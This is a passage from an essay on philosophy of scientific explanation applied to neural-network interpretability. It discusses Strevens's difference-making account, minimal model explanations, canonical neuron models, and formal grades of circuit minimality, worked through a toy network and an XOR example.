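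To remove the excess precision, the optimizing procedure also weakens premises. It would replace the exact figures with "the rock weighs over 100 grams and hits the window at more than 5 metres per second". A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the rules. The new model may refer only to influences that the original model included, and it may contain only statements that the original entails. Among the models that meet these conditions, the procedure selects the one with the best combination of three qualities:

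- generality, the range of possible systems of which the model would be true;
- cohesion, which requires the different ways of making the model true to form a connected set;
- accuracy, how closely the outcome that the model entails matches the event.

Strevens calls the result an explanatory kernel. An event can have several kernels, and Potochnik notes in *Explanation and Understanding* that a factor counts as a difference-maker if it appears in any of them.

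Cohesion keeps explanations from becoming too general. In Weatherson's example, Sam is vomiting after eating a carton of raw eggs. Saying that someone bought the eggs at midday adds nothing to the explanation. But weaker premises aren't always better. "Sam ate a carton of raw eggs or drank a bottle of vodka" is obviously a worse explanation, even though it is true, still entails the vomiting and covers more cases. Weatherson calls the task of saying why the middle explanation, which cites only the eggs, is just right the Goldilocks problem.

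Strevens rules out "eggs or vodka" because the ways of making it true fall into two groups with nothing in between. "Suzy threw a brick at between 5 and 30 miles per hour" avoids this problem because each speed in the range has neighbours that are also in the range. The fastest and slowest throws may be very different, as long as a chain of small steps connects them. Hall (2012) points out in *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth* that the steps have to connect whole processes, not just their starting points. Two launches of a projectile could be almost identical, yet one projectile hits the window while the other misses but breaks the sound barrier, and the boom shatters the glass.

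### Both procedures on the toy network

Suppose the explanandum is that the margin is at least 9. In the starting model, thirteen premises give the components' contributions, and another is that the network adds them up. The model also needs the assumption that no component contributes less than zero. Otherwise, deleting the premise about d1 would leave open that d1 contributes −5.

Elimination can remove the premises about all ten d's, because a, b and c already guarantee a margin of 9. The premises about a, b and c must all stay, because the guaranteed margin falls to 4 without a, 6 without b and 8 without c. This leaves three named components, the same ones as in the 90% circuit.

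The result depends on the order of deletion, though. If we delete c first, a, b and the ten d's still add up to exactly 9, so we can't delete any of them. Elimination can therefore end with either of two lists, one of which contains every d. If being on either list is enough to make a component a difference-maker, then d1 makes a difference to the margin's being at least 9 after all.

The optimizing procedure can go further and replace all thirteen premises with a single one, "the contributions sum to at least 9". Given that no contribution is negative, each of the two lists entails this premise, but neither list follows from it, because it would also be true of a network in which a contributed 9 nats and everything else contributed nothing.

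A researcher who wanted the fewest parts would choose the list of a, b and c. Strevens's procedure would instead select the sum, if it is cohesive, because the sum carries less information about the components, even though it covers all thirteen. Minimality in his account therefore depends on how much information a description contains, not on how many parts it covers.

Which components elimination leaves depends on how exactly one states the explanandum.

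| Explanandum | What elimination can leave | After weakening |
|---|---|---|
| The margin is at least 8 | a and b | The contributions sum to at least 8 |
| The margin is at least 9 | a, b and c; or a, b and the ten d's | The contributions sum to at least 9 |
| The margin is exactly 10 | all thirteen components | The contributions sum to exactly 10 |

The 0.1 nats from d1 don't affect whether the margin is at least 8, only how far it exceeds 8. But they are as necessary as the 5 nats from a for the margin to be exactly 10.

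A coarser explanandum does not always shorten the list of difference-makers. If the explanandum is only that the network ranks A above B, any one of the thirteen components would be enough on its own, so for each component, some series of deletions leaves only that one. Component d1 therefore counts as a difference-maker even though ablating it would not change the ranking. Strevens's criterion is whether d1 is an indispensable part of some derivation of the event, not whether the event would still have occurred without it.

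A more serious problem is that the weakened premise barely explains anything. The margin is the sum of the contributions, so "the margin is at least 9 because the contributions sum to at least 9" comes close to repeating the explanandum. It counts as a causal model only because the components produce their contributions before the network adds them up. Strevens does allow an explanation to be extended by tracing the difference-makers further back in time, in this case by asking what produced the contributions. But according to Potochnik, he treats this as optional for anyone who only wants to understand the event fully. Unless the sum fails the test of cohesion, he seems committed to calling this thin explanation complete.

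### What makes a description cohesive

Whether the sum is cohesive depends on how we measure nearness. It is cohesive if we treat each possible state of the network as a point with thirteen coordinates, one for each component's contribution. The points whose coordinates sum to at least 9 all lie on one side of a flat boundary, and so does the straight line between any two of them. For example, halfway between a network in which a contributes all 9 nats and one in which d1 does, a and d1 contribute 4.5 nats each, which still total 9.

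Strevens, however, measures nearness by fundamental physics, which for a network would mean the physics of the chip. In the common 32-bit format for storing numbers, 2 and the largest number below it differ in 31 of their 32 bits, so two states that are close in the network's arithmetic may be far apart in its hardware. The same network can also run on chips of quite different designs. If cohesion depends on physics, the sum probably fails to be cohesive, but so would "a contributes at least 4 nats" and almost every other claim in interpretability.

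The network's arithmetic seems a better basis. The input and the weights (the numbers set by training) determine every later value, much as physics is supposed to determine what happens to the window. The arithmetic also avoids one standard objection to Strevens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers doubt whether physics describes causal relations at all, partly because its laws seem to lack the asymmetry between cause and effect. But a network's calculations run in one direction, from input to output.

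Strevens's account allows an explanation to take a lower level for granted, and he calls whatever it presupposes its framework. If we ask why a man survived given that he had swallowed poison, the poisoning is part of the framework and the antidote made the difference. Similarly, a circuit explanation presupposes that the chip does arithmetic correctly. But Strevens ranks explanations that depend on a framework below "standalone" ones, which don't, and this ranking has drawn a lot of criticism.

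Much of the argument concerns the Lotka-Volterra equations, with which ecologists model populations of predators and prey:

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

Here x is the number of prey and y the number of predators. The prey multiply at rate α, the predators die off at rate γ, and the xy terms represent what happens when the two meet. The equations apply both to lions hunting zebras and to spiders catching flies, which are very different physical processes. Strevens therefore accepts them only within a framework in which one population eats the other, and he thinks an explanation would be better if it specified how a particular predator catches its prey.

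Potochnik replies that biologists don't treat such explanations as second best. Fitness, heritability and camouflage are also properties that very different physical arrangements can have, and biologists use them constantly and seldom try to replace them. If standalone explanations were superior, we would expect science to move towards them. The objection matters because Strevens presents his account as a description of the explanations people give. He could answer that ecologists ought to prefer standalone explanations, but then he would be defending a claim about how people should explain things. The reviewers in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews think he is doing that anyway, since he relies more on intuitions about invented cases than on scientific practice or psychology.

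Strevens's reason for the ranking, which Potochnik quotes, is that he does not see how to formulate a constraint that excludes "eggs or vodka" and still lets an explanation without a framework treat some parts as black boxes. This is not a strong reason, because it makes the low rank of the predator-prey equations a side effect of solving a different problem. Potochnik would keep frameworks and drop the ranking. That seems right for circuits, since no one thinks an explanation of how GPT-2 Small picks "Mary" would be better if it included the transistors.

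Still, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Strevens with noticing that it is puzzling when very different systems obey the same law. Physicists can sometimes explain why they do, as with the renormalization methods used for magnets and fluids.

Weatherson finds a similar difficulty in economics. In auctions for oil tracts in the Gulf of Mexico, firms that already drilled on a neighbouring tract made large profits on the tracts they won, while firms without one roughly broke even. Kenneth Hendricks and Robert Porter explained this with a simple game in which one bidder knows the tract's value and the other doesn't. If the value x is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the informed bidder's best strategy is to offer x/2, and the other's is to pick a bid at random between 0 and 1/2. The uninformed bidder then breaks even on average, as firms without a neighbouring tract roughly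 did.

The explanation works if firms behave roughly like this, but they might do so because they are highly rational, because they worry that their plans will leak, or because the firms that bid differently have gone out of business. These processes have little in common physically, and Weatherson doubts that they form a cohesive set in Strevens's sense. He still suspects that something like Strevens's solution to the Goldilocks problem is right.

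Hall suggests a different basis for cohesion. He would count processes as similar when grouping them helps us organise our causal knowledge of a field. He illustrates this with a sequence that begins 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, 2, 5. The sequence looks random, but writing it in rows of four reveals its pattern without adding any information. The columns are the odd numbers, the powers of two, the Fibonacci numbers and the primes.

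Hall admits that nobody has yet worked out a theory of good organisation, but his proposal suits neural networks better than Strevens's because researchers can partly test it. The sum of contributions would be a cohesive description if treating components that contribute the same amount alike led to generalisations that held for other prompts and models. It would be a poor description if d1 and d2 each contributed 0.1 nats on this prompt but behaved quite differently on others.

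### Small difference-makers and idealisation

When the explanandum is exact, elimination keeps even the smallest influences, which Strevens does not always want. In one of his examples, the explanandum is the exact orbit of Mars. The other planets pull on Mars slightly, so they are difference-makers. Strevens still allows an explanation to omit them, which makes it slightly less accurate but more general. He says that difference-makers omitted in this way "literally make no contribution to our understanding" of the orbit.

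Potochnik objects that this breaks the link between making a difference and being relevant, which was the account's central idea. It also seems too strong, because an astronomer sometimes wants to know about the pull of the other planets. Potochnik would instead put the small factors into the framework, from which a different question can bring them back out. If someone asks why, given the pull of the sun, Mars has its exact orbit, the pull of the other planets becomes the answer.

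The toy network works the same way. Given that a, b and c contribute 9 nats, the margin is 10 because of the d's. But given that the d's contribute 1 nat between them, the margin is at least 9 because of a and b, and c is not part of the explanation. Moving something else into the framework can therefore make a component relevant or irrelevant, even though the network hasn't changed.

Strevens's trade-off might justify the 90% circuit as an explanation of the margin of 10, since a, b and c give 9, but it doesn't specify how close is close enough. The reviewers in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complain that he never defines how to measure generality, cohesion or accuracy, or how much of one is worth giving up for another. A researcher therefore cannot use his account to decide whether to stop at 85% faithfulness or at 95%.

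Scientists also leave things out by making assumptions they know to be false. The standard explanation of why a gas's pressure is inversely proportional to its volume (Boyle's law) assumes that gas molecules are infinitely small and never collide. Strevens argues that this idealisation does no harm, because collisions make no difference to whether a gas obeys the law. He adds that it can be informative, because by denying something everyone knows to be true, the scientist signals that it does not matter here.

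On Weatherson's reading of Strevens, these statements are not really false. An economist who assumes that drivers can find out petrol prices at no cost is claiming only that the cost is near zero. How near it must be depends on what is being explained. A cost small enough to ignore when explaining why four neighbouring petrol stations charge the same price may be too large to ignore when explaining why they all put up such big signs.

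A researcher who sets d1 to d10 to zero and studies only a, b and c is idealising in this sense. This is harmless if the explanandum is that the margin is at least 8, because the margin stays at or above 8 as long as the d's contribute at least −1 nat in total. But it is a mistake if the explanandum is that the margin is exactly 10.

*Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* treats Strevens's defence of idealisation as an instance of the standard view, which typically justifies idealisations one at a time. This can fail when there are many weak components. If the explanandum is that the margin is at least 9.5, ignoring up to five of the d's is harmless, but ignoring six is not. Researchers who checked each weak component separately would conclude that they could drop all ten.

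### Whether leaving things out is a virtue in itself

Economists and biologists sometimes explain the state of a system by showing that it would have ended up there from any starting point. Strevens argues that such an explanation should not include the path the system actually took, because the path made no difference.

The philosopher Elliott Sober would see no harm in including the extra detail. He argued in 1999 that the worst one can say of lower-level detail is that it "explains too much". In the toy network, a list of all thirteen contributions explains why the margin is exactly 10. That is more than was asked, but it also explains why the margin is at least 9.

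This is a good defence of details that contribute to the outcome, as the d's do, but it works less well for details that contribute nothing. In an example of Wesley Salmon's, a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Including the pills in the explanation not only adds surplus information but also suggests that they helped prevent pregnancy. Elimination easily removes the pills, because the man's sex is enough to explain the outcome without them.

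Bradley's *Should Explanations Omit the Details?* develops Sober's side of the argument by dividing an explanation into a base, which gives the particular facts, and a link, which connects them to the outcome. In one example, a conductor is annoyed because Bob coughed, though anyone's cough would have had the same effect. Bradley holds that the best explanation combines the base "Bob coughed" with the link "if someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed". Leaving Bob out of the link makes it more informative, because it then covers coughs from anyone, whereas leaving him out of the base only loses information. On this view, omitting a detail helps when it makes a conditional logically stronger, but is never good for its own sake.

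Bradley also responds to the claim that only difference-makers belong in an explanation. Whether a detail makes a difference depends on the alternative it is compared with, as in Craver and Kaplan's contrasts. Suppose a pigeon trained to peck at red cards pecks at a scarlet one. The fact that the card is scarlet rather than turquoise explains the peck, but the fact that it is scarlet rather than maroon does not, since the pigeon would have pecked at a maroon card too. The detailed description therefore explains the peck when given the right contrast, and contrasts alone give no reason to omit detail.

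For the toy network, Bradley would recommend pairing a base that gives all thirteen contributions with the link "if the contributions sum to at least 9, the margin is at least 9". This improves on the weakened premise alone because it includes what each component did. It also shows how much Bradley and Strevens agree, since the abstract description Strevens is looking for reappears in Bradley's link.

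However, if more information in the base is always better, as Bradley holds, then adding that Socrates held the cup in his left hand improves the explanation of his death by hemlock. Bradley accepts this awkward consequence and tries to make it more plausible by imagining someone who believes that a god, Dexter, gives an antidote to anyone who drinks hemlock with the right hand. Such a person would be puzzled without the detail, but this shows only that the detail can correct a false belief. Strevens's procedure would delete the detail, which is the more sensible result because the choice of hand had nothing to do with the death.

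Weslake (2010), in *Explanatory Depth*, defends abstraction without Strevens's test. He treats it as one virtue among several and defines it by the range of possible situations to which a whole explanation applies. He does not think anyone can measure this range, but one explanation is clearly more abstract than another if it covers all the same situations and more. By that criterion, "the contributions sum to at least 9" is more abstract than the list of thirteen contributions. The two lists that elimination can leave cannot be ranked this way, because each covers networks that the other does not. Weslake's main argument for counting abstraction as a virtue is that this best explains how the higher-level sciences can give deeper explanations than physics. Bradley objects that this argument is circular, since someone who prefers lower-level explanations would not grant that the higher-level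 sciences can give deeper ones.

Clarke (2015), in *The explanatory virtue of abstracting away from idiosyncratic and messy detail*, gives a more direct reason for leaving out detail. In his example, Eve hallucinates after taking 2,500 milligrams of mescaline, when anything over 1,000 would have been enough. Saying that she took over 1,000 milligrams is less precise about the dose, but it lets the listener infer that 1,200 would also have made her hallucinate and that 800 would not. Clarke avoids Strevens's notion of difference-making, which he considers very restrictive, and relies instead on Woodward's idea that explanations are better when they answer more questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

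But Clarke's argument doesn't really favour omission. The threshold is the useful information, and an explanation that also gave the exact dose would convey just as much. His argument also applies only to what he calls laconic explanations, which cite a factor and leave the listener to infer the generalisation behind it. If the explanation states the generalisation, the listener doesn't have to infer it, and Clarke's position is then close to Bradley's.

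Circuit diagrams are often laconic in this way. If a paper explains why the margin is at least 9 by citing a, b and c, a reader will probably infer that the network needs c and that the d's do nothing. Both inferences are wrong, because the ten d's together can replace c. Adding the d's to the diagram would wrongly suggest that all thirteen components are necessary. The paper could prevent these misreadings by giving each component's contribution and stating that the total has to reach 9.

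## Minimal model explanations: showing why details do not matter

Once Strevens's procedures have deleted a detail, the explanation no longer mentions it. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice think that in some sciences, the most important part of the explanation is why a detail can be left out. *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014) discusses models so simplified that they barely resemble anything real, yet reproduce the large-scale behaviour of many different systems. Batterman and Rice argue that such a model explains because someone has shown that the details separating it from the real systems are irrelevant, not because it shares features with those systems.

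### A fluid on a grid

Their main example is the lattice gas automaton, a model of fluids. Its particles sit on a hexagonal grid, and each has one of six directions of motion. At every step, a particle moves one place in its direction. When particles collide and their momenta cancel out, each turns by 60 degrees. With thousands of particles and steps, the result looks much like a real fluid once it is averaged over neighbouring places. In a pipe, for example, the momentum across the flow follows a parabola with its peak in the middle, as it does when water flows smoothly.

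Real molecules do not move on a grid in six directions, so why does the model work? One could answer that it has three features in common with real fluids:

- locality, because each particle affects only its neighbours;
- conservation, because collisions do not change the number of particles or their total momentum;
- symmetry, because the fluid behaves the same way in every direction.

Batterman and Rice agree that the model and the fluids share these features, but they think a list of them doesn't explain why the features are necessary for the behaviour, why the other details are irrelevant to it, or why such different fluids have them in common.

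Their answers rely on renormalization, a method that physicists use to remove detail from a model step by step. For example, a physicist might start with a grid of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down. She divides the grid into blocks of four, replaces each block with one magnet that points the way most of the four did (or a random way if they tie), and shrinks the new grid to the old spacing. The grid now has a quarter as many magnets, but near a critical point, such as the temperature at which iron loses its magnetism, its large-scale behaviour stays the same.

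If physicists repeat this many times, systems that began with very different details can end up in the same state, called a fixed point, which further rounds do not change. All the systems that reach the same fixed point form a universality class. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns*, a later paper in this tradition, counts possible systems as well as real ones, so the class can include systems that nobody has built.

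Very different systems, such as magnets and boiling liquids, can belong to the same class. Near a magnet's critical temperature, its magnetisation is proportional to |t|^β, where t measures the distance from that temperature. The density difference between a liquid and its vapour follows the same law with the same exponent β. Saatsi and Reutlinger (2017), in *Taking Reductionism to the Limit*, explain that the exponents depend on a few general facts, including the number of spatial dimensions and the symmetry of the quantity that changes at the transition, but not on the liquid's chemistry.

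Batterman and Rice claim that renormalization answers all three of their questions. The repeated averaging eliminates the irrelevant details, and as a by-product physicists discover which features the systems in the class share and must have to behave as they do.

They extend the idea to biology with Ronald Fisher's explanation of why many species have about as many males as females. If males are rare, a newborn male has better mating prospects than a newborn female, so parents disposed to have sons will have more grandchildren. Genes for having sons then spread until males are no longer rare. The same argument applies if females are rare, so the population settles where parents devote equal resources to each sex. That means equal numbers if sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, and two daughters for every son if a son takes twice as much. How the animals court or raise their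 young matters only through its effect on the resources each son or daughter takes.

### How this differs from Strevens

Batterman and Rice group Strevens with Kaplan and Craver because all three hold that a model explains by accurately representing the relevant features of its target. The three disagree only about which features are relevant. Batterman and Rice deny that accuracy makes a minimal model explanatory, even when the model represents a few features accurately.

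On Strevens's account, an explanation of why the toy network's margin is at least 8 can cite just a and b. The explanation does not include the reason for omitting the d's, which is that the derivation works without them. Batterman and Rice would include that reason. They would also ask why many networks with different weak components all have a margin of at least 8, rather than why this one does.

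Their version of the norm of minimality therefore favours very simple models, but it also requires researchers to explain why whatever they leave out is irrelevant.

The philosopher Marc Lange raised three objections to Batterman and Rice in 2015, and *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, by McKenna, defends them. One objection is that the grid and the water belong to the same universality class, so if shared membership is enough for the grid to explain the water's behaviour, the water should also explain the grid's. Scientists do not explain their simple models by appeal to messy real systems. McKenna replies that Batterman and Rice were trying to explain why so many physically different fluids flow alike, not why one fluid flows as it does.

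This answers Lange but somewhat weakens the original claim. Batterman and Rice describe the models themselves as explanatory. On McKenna's reading, the grid explains nothing on its own, and most of the explanation comes from the mathematics that puts it in the same class as water.

Lange also suspects that reaching the same fixed point is just another common feature. McKenna replies that it may be, but that it does not specify how accurate a model has to be, as a common-features account should. This part of the dispute is largely about labels. Whatever we call it, reaching a fixed point is very different from having a certain component, because nobody could discover it by taking a single system apart.

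Lange's remaining objection is that an explanation can be complete even if it raises further questions. If symmetry explains how a fluid flows, it is a separate question why the fluid has that symmetry. McKenna answers that without the broader account, we could not tell whether the grid's resemblance to water was a coincidence, or how far to trust it.

### Whether anyone needs the demonstration

Povich (2016), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, argues that renormalization alone cannot answer the three questions and that an explanation does not need those answers.

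Povich distinguishes showing that a detail is irrelevant from showing why. For example, the cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but appears to be irrelevant to consciousness. Knowing this does not tell us why. Renormalization similarly establishes that the large-scale behaviour stays the same without certain details. Saying that the details are irrelevant because the behaviour stays the same without them only repeats that result.

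Renormalization also doesn't explain why water has the symmetry that the model requires while some liquid crystals lack it. Physicists have to study the particular fluids to explain that. Many liquid crystals have rod-shaped particles, which favour some directions over others. In Fisher's case, biologists would have to find out why sons and daughters take equal resources to raise in sheep but not in bees.

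Povich argues that the answers are unnecessary. Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a slope because they are roughly spherical. Their shape explains this shared behaviour, even if we don't explain why colour makes no difference to rolling or why fruit and bowling balls are both round. There may be no good answer to why they are both round, but we have still explained why they roll. Povich adds that if we had to explain every fact an explanation cites, we would never finish.

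Povich holds that an explanation represents what the phenomenon depends on, causally or not, and so lets us work out what would have happened if things had been different. On this view, renormalization is a way of discovering what matters. Saatsi and Reutlinger also explain universality by counterfactual dependence, and they find Batterman's account unconvincing.

The rolling example seems easy partly because everyone already knows that colour does not affect rolling. Someone who did not know this could reasonably ask for evidence before accepting an explanation that left colour out. Rolling balls of the same shape but different colours would be enough, even without a theory of why colour has no effect. Povich is probably right that the explanation need not include such a theory, but a researcher who omits a detail still needs grounds for thinking it irrelevant. *Universality and Modeling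 Limiting Behaviors* uses universality in this more modest way, to justify explaining with an idealised model, and does not defend any particular account of explanation.

### Neurons that fire alike

Kaplan and Craver wrote that noticing a similar pattern in other systems might help in the search for mechanisms but "does nothing to explain the phenomenon". Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, answers with a case in which the phenomenon to be explained is the pattern shared across systems.

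In 1948 Alan Hodgkin injected current into single neurons from crabs and sorted them into three classes by how they responded. Class I neurons start firing very slowly and speed up smoothly as the current rises. Class II neurons start at a higher rate, which changes little, and class III neurons do not keep firing. Neuroscientists have since found class I neurons in many animals, including in most of the mammalian cortex, although the cells differ greatly in their molecules. There are over a hundred kinds of potassium channel alone, and a single neuron typically has more than a dozen kinds of channel.

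To explain why such different cells fire alike, neuroscientists simplify detailed models of them. Some variables change much faster than others, so neuroscientists replace a fast variable with the value it quickly approaches. This leaves two variables, one for what drives the cell to fire and one for what brings it back to rest. As the current rises, class I models undergo the same change, called a saddle-node on invariant circle bifurcation. A resting state and a threshold state merge and vanish, leaving a closed loop that the cell's state travels around repeatedly, with one spike per trip.

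In 1986 Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell proved that every model in a broad family with this bifurcation transforms into one equation, the canonical model:

θ′ = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ)r

Here θ is the cell's position on the loop and r represents the input. When r is negative, θ settles at a resting point. When r is positive, there is no resting point, and each trip around the loop takes π/√r in the model's units of time. The firing rate is therefore √r/π, which rises smoothly from zero, as it does in class I neurons. The transformation carries solutions of the original model to solutions of the canonical one, so the simplification adds no behaviour that the original lacked.

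Ross argues that the canonical model fails the 3M requirement. Kaplan requires only that at least one variable correspond to a part of the mechanism, but r is an input and θ describes the behaviour of the whole cell, much as φ described the movement of the fingers. Adding details about one cell's channels would not help, because the explanation would no longer apply to the other cells. Ross uses Batterman's distinction between why something happens in a particular case and why it happens generally. Mechanists can explain why a particular rat neuron fires as it does, but that does not answer the general question of why crab and rat neurons fire alike.

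The theorem is a good example of what Batterman and Rice want. It shows that differences between channels do not matter as long as the cell has the right bifurcation, but it does not explain why cells with such different channels all have it, a limit that Povich's objection brings out.

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta has used a different case against Kaplan. When a neuron in the visual cortex responds to a bar at its preferred angle, adding a second bar at another angle weakens the response. David Heeger modelled this in 1992 by dividing each cell's drive by the total drive of the cells around it:

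Rᵢ = Eᵢ / (σ² + Σ Eⱼ)

Eᵢ is the cell's own drive, the sum runs over all cells in the local population, and σ² is a constant. If σ² is 1 and only one cell is active, with a drive of 10, its response is 10/11, or about 0.91. If the second bar adds another 10 to the total, the response falls to 10/21, or about 0.48.

Researchers have since fitted the same equation, known as normalization, to the retina, the auditory cortex and the smell system of insects. The biological mechanism seems to differ from one system to another. Neuroscientists therefore describe normalization as a canonical neural computation, an operation that the brain repeats in many places by different means. Chirimuuta argues that normalization is widespread because of what it does for the system. In early vision, for example, it makes the signals of neighbouring cells less redundant, so the cells can transmit more information.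 Such an explanation covers why the computation is useful but not how the cells carry it out.

Mechanists have accepted part of this. Wajnerman Paz (2017) agrees that canonical computations require some pluralism about explanation but argues that they are compatible with some mechanistic generalisations. Craver and Kaplan's later principle also weakens the charge that mechanists want ever more detail, because differences between channels are irrelevant to a behaviour that all class I neurons share. A mechanist could even claim the intermediate step in Ross's example as mechanistic, because the two variables left after the first simplification represent kinds of process found in every class I neuron. This reply does not work for θ, so Ross still has a counterexample to 3M as a requirement on every explanatory model.

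The evidence is stronger for the models of neuronal firing than for normalization. Ermentrout and Kopell proved that a family of models behaves alike near the onset of firing. For normalization, researchers have found one equation that fits many systems and a plausible reason why it would be useful. Chirimuuta acknowledges that neuroscience has no equivalent here of the mathematics that shows physicists why small details do not matter.

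### What a demonstration would require for a neural network

Interpretability research is closer to the normalization case. Researchers sometimes find the same algorithm in several networks, such as a circuit for in-context learning found in three models. This is evidence that networks can differ in detail and still use the same algorithm, but it does not show that the details are irrelevant.

One reason is that a small sample of networks can miss exceptions. If one network in five were an exception, three networks chosen at random would include no exceptions about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

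A more basic problem is that differences can compensate for each other. In the toy network, c contributes 1 nat and the weak d's contribute 1 nat in total. Suppose a second network has the same a and b, but its c contributes 0.2 nats and its d's contribute 1.8. Both networks have a margin of 10 nats. A researcher who saw the same behaviour despite different d's might conclude that the d's do not matter. But ablating them would lower the margin by 1 nat in the first network and by 1.8 in the second.

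A better test is to change the weak components while holding everything else fixed. Giving the first network the second one's weak contributions raises its margin to 10.8, and the reverse exchange lowers the second network's margin to 9.2. The weak components therefore affect the exact margin in both networks, but exchanging them leaves both margins above 9.

Ross's example and the fluid model suggest what a full demonstration for networks would need:

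1. a precise statement of the behaviour and of the class of networks, including networks that nobody has trained yet;
2. a description of how the details can vary within that class, with a proof or systematic tests that the behaviour survives this variation while the rest of the network stays fixed;
3. an account of what has to stay fixed, with evidence that the behaviour changes without it.

Suppose the behaviour is a margin of at least 8, and a, b and c contribute 9 nats in total in every network in the class. If someone proved that training never takes the weak components' total below −1 nat, we could ignore their individual values in every network in the class, however many there were. We could not ignore c as well, because a and b alone would guarantee a margin of only 7.

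The proof would not explain why training produces a, b and c. Povich would say that an explanation of the shared margin does not need this, and that seems right. But a researcher would need to know it to predict whether the next network will have the same circuit. An answer might follow the form of Fisher's argument, with training in place of natural selection. It would have to show that training leads to these components from a wide range of starting points.

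We can easily prove that one detail of a neural network, the order of the neurons within a layer, makes no difference to its behaviour. If we swap two neurons in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, the network gives the same output for every input. Like Ermentrout and Kopell's result, this is a proof that a transformation preserves what matters. But it covers only networks that are identical apart from the order of their neurons, and separately trained networks usually differ in much more than that.

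## What it means for a circuit to be minimal

Researchers usually make a circuit minimal by deleting any component it can lose while staying faithful. But a circuit that becomes unfaithful after any single deletion may become faithful again after a second one, so what "minimal" means depends on which deletions researchers have tried. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) distinguish four grades of minimality in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*.

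### Four grades of minimality

Each grade presupposes a yes-or-no test of faithfulness, such as a margin of at least 9. How strict to make the test is a separate choice. A circuit that passes the test is:

- quasi-minimal if it contains at least one component whose removal makes it fail;
- locally minimal if removing any single component makes it fail;
- subset-minimal if removing any group of components, large or small, makes it fail;
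- cardinally minimal if no circuit in the whole network passes with fewer components.

A circuit that meets one grade also meets the weaker ones, provided that an empty circuit fails the test.

Hadad and colleagues illustrate the grades with a small network that has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and six components:

v1 = x2

v2 = v3 = x1

v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2

v6 = x2 ⊕ x2 = 0

The network combines all six components with ⊕, "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Any value combined with itself gives 0, so v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and the network outputs x2. A circuit is faithful if it also outputs x2 for every input when the ablated components are set to 0.

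| Circuit | Highest grade | Why |
|---|---|---|
| v1 to v6 | quasi-minimal | Removing v1 leaves 0, which is wrong, but removing v6 changes nothing. |
| v1, v2, v3 | locally minimal | Removing v1 leaves 0, and removing v2 or v3 leaves x1 ⊕ x2. Removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which is right. |
| v2, v4 | subset-minimal | Together they give x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2) = x2, and neither does so alone. But v1 does it with one component. |
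| v1 | cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit is smaller. |

The first row differs from the original paper, which uses v1 to v5 as its quasi-minimal example. That circuit is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five breaks it. For example, if v2 is removed, nothing cancels v3.

The network is small enough to check all 64 possible circuits. Sixteen are faithful, and all of these are quasi-minimal. Eight are locally minimal, five are subset-minimal and one is cardinally minimal. The five subset-minimal circuits are v1 alone and the four pairs that combine either v2 or v3 with either v4 or v5. Two researchers could therefore find subset-minimal circuits for the same behaviour that share no components.

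### The cost of each grade

The standard greedy algorithm starts with the whole network and goes through the components in a fixed order, deleting each one if the remaining circuit is still faithful and keeping it otherwise. A component kept early in the pass may become removable after later deletions, so a more thorough version repeats the pass until nothing changes. For quasi-minimality alone, a binary search is enough. It deletes a block of components from the start of the list, lengthening the block if the circuit is still faithful and shortening it if not, until it finds a single component whose deletion, along with all those before it, makes the circuit unfaithful.

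| Procedure | What it guarantees | Checks for 13 components | Checks for GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | a quasi-minimal circuit | 4 | 15 |
| One greedy pass | a quasi-minimal circuit at some point in the pass | 13 | 32,491 |
| Repeated greedy passes | a locally minimal circuit | up to 91 | up to about 528 million |
| Testing every circuit | a cardinally minimal circuit | 8,192 | 2 to the power 32,491 |

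The table omits subset-minimality because none of the greedy procedures guarantees it in general. Suppose a network computes r(x) − r(x) + x for inputs between 0 and 1, using a separate component for each term. Deleting any one of the three changes the output, so the greedy algorithm keeps them all. But the first two cancel each other, so deleting both would leave the output unchanged. Language models also contain components with opposing effects, such as the heads in GPT-2 Small that make the correct name less likely.

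The problem does not arise if the faithfulness test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. One greedy pass then produces a subset-minimal circuit. If the circuit failed without a component, any smaller circuit without that component must also fail, so the algorithm doesn't need to test the component again.

Hadad and colleagues also describe a way to make the test monotonic. They require the circuit to stay faithful for every combination of values that the ablated components could take over a range of inputs, rather than for one fixed set of values. A component added to the circuit takes its normal value, which the test already covered, so the larger circuit passes too.

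This stricter test takes much longer to run. On small networks that classify handwritten digits, Hadad and colleagues compared an ordinary search, which checks faithfulness on sample images, with one that proves it for all slightly altered versions of those images. The ordinary search took 0.3 seconds and found circuits of 12.6 neurons on average, but only 19% of them stayed faithful under the small alterations. The search with proofs took about ten minutes and found circuits of 15.8 neurons on average, all of which stayed faithful. So a few neurons that looked unnecessary on the samples may have been needed for slightly altered versions of them.

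When the test is monotonic, blocking sets offer a shortcut to the smallest faithful circuit. A blocking set is a set of components whose removal makes the full network fail the test. A faithful circuit must include at least one component from every blocking set, and the smallest circuit that does so is cardinally minimal. The search can be very hard in the worst case, but existing solvers often find this circuit. Even a partial list of blocking sets gives a lower limit on the circuit's size. In some of the experiments, the greedy algorithm's circuit matched that limit, which proves that no smaller faithful circuit exists.

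### Minimal circuits with and without the weak components

In the toy network, every contribution is positive, so "the margin is at least 9" is a monotonic test. The network still passes if the margin falls by 1 nat. The minimal blocking sets are a alone, b alone, and c with any one of the d's, since removing c and one d lowers the margin by 1.1 nats.

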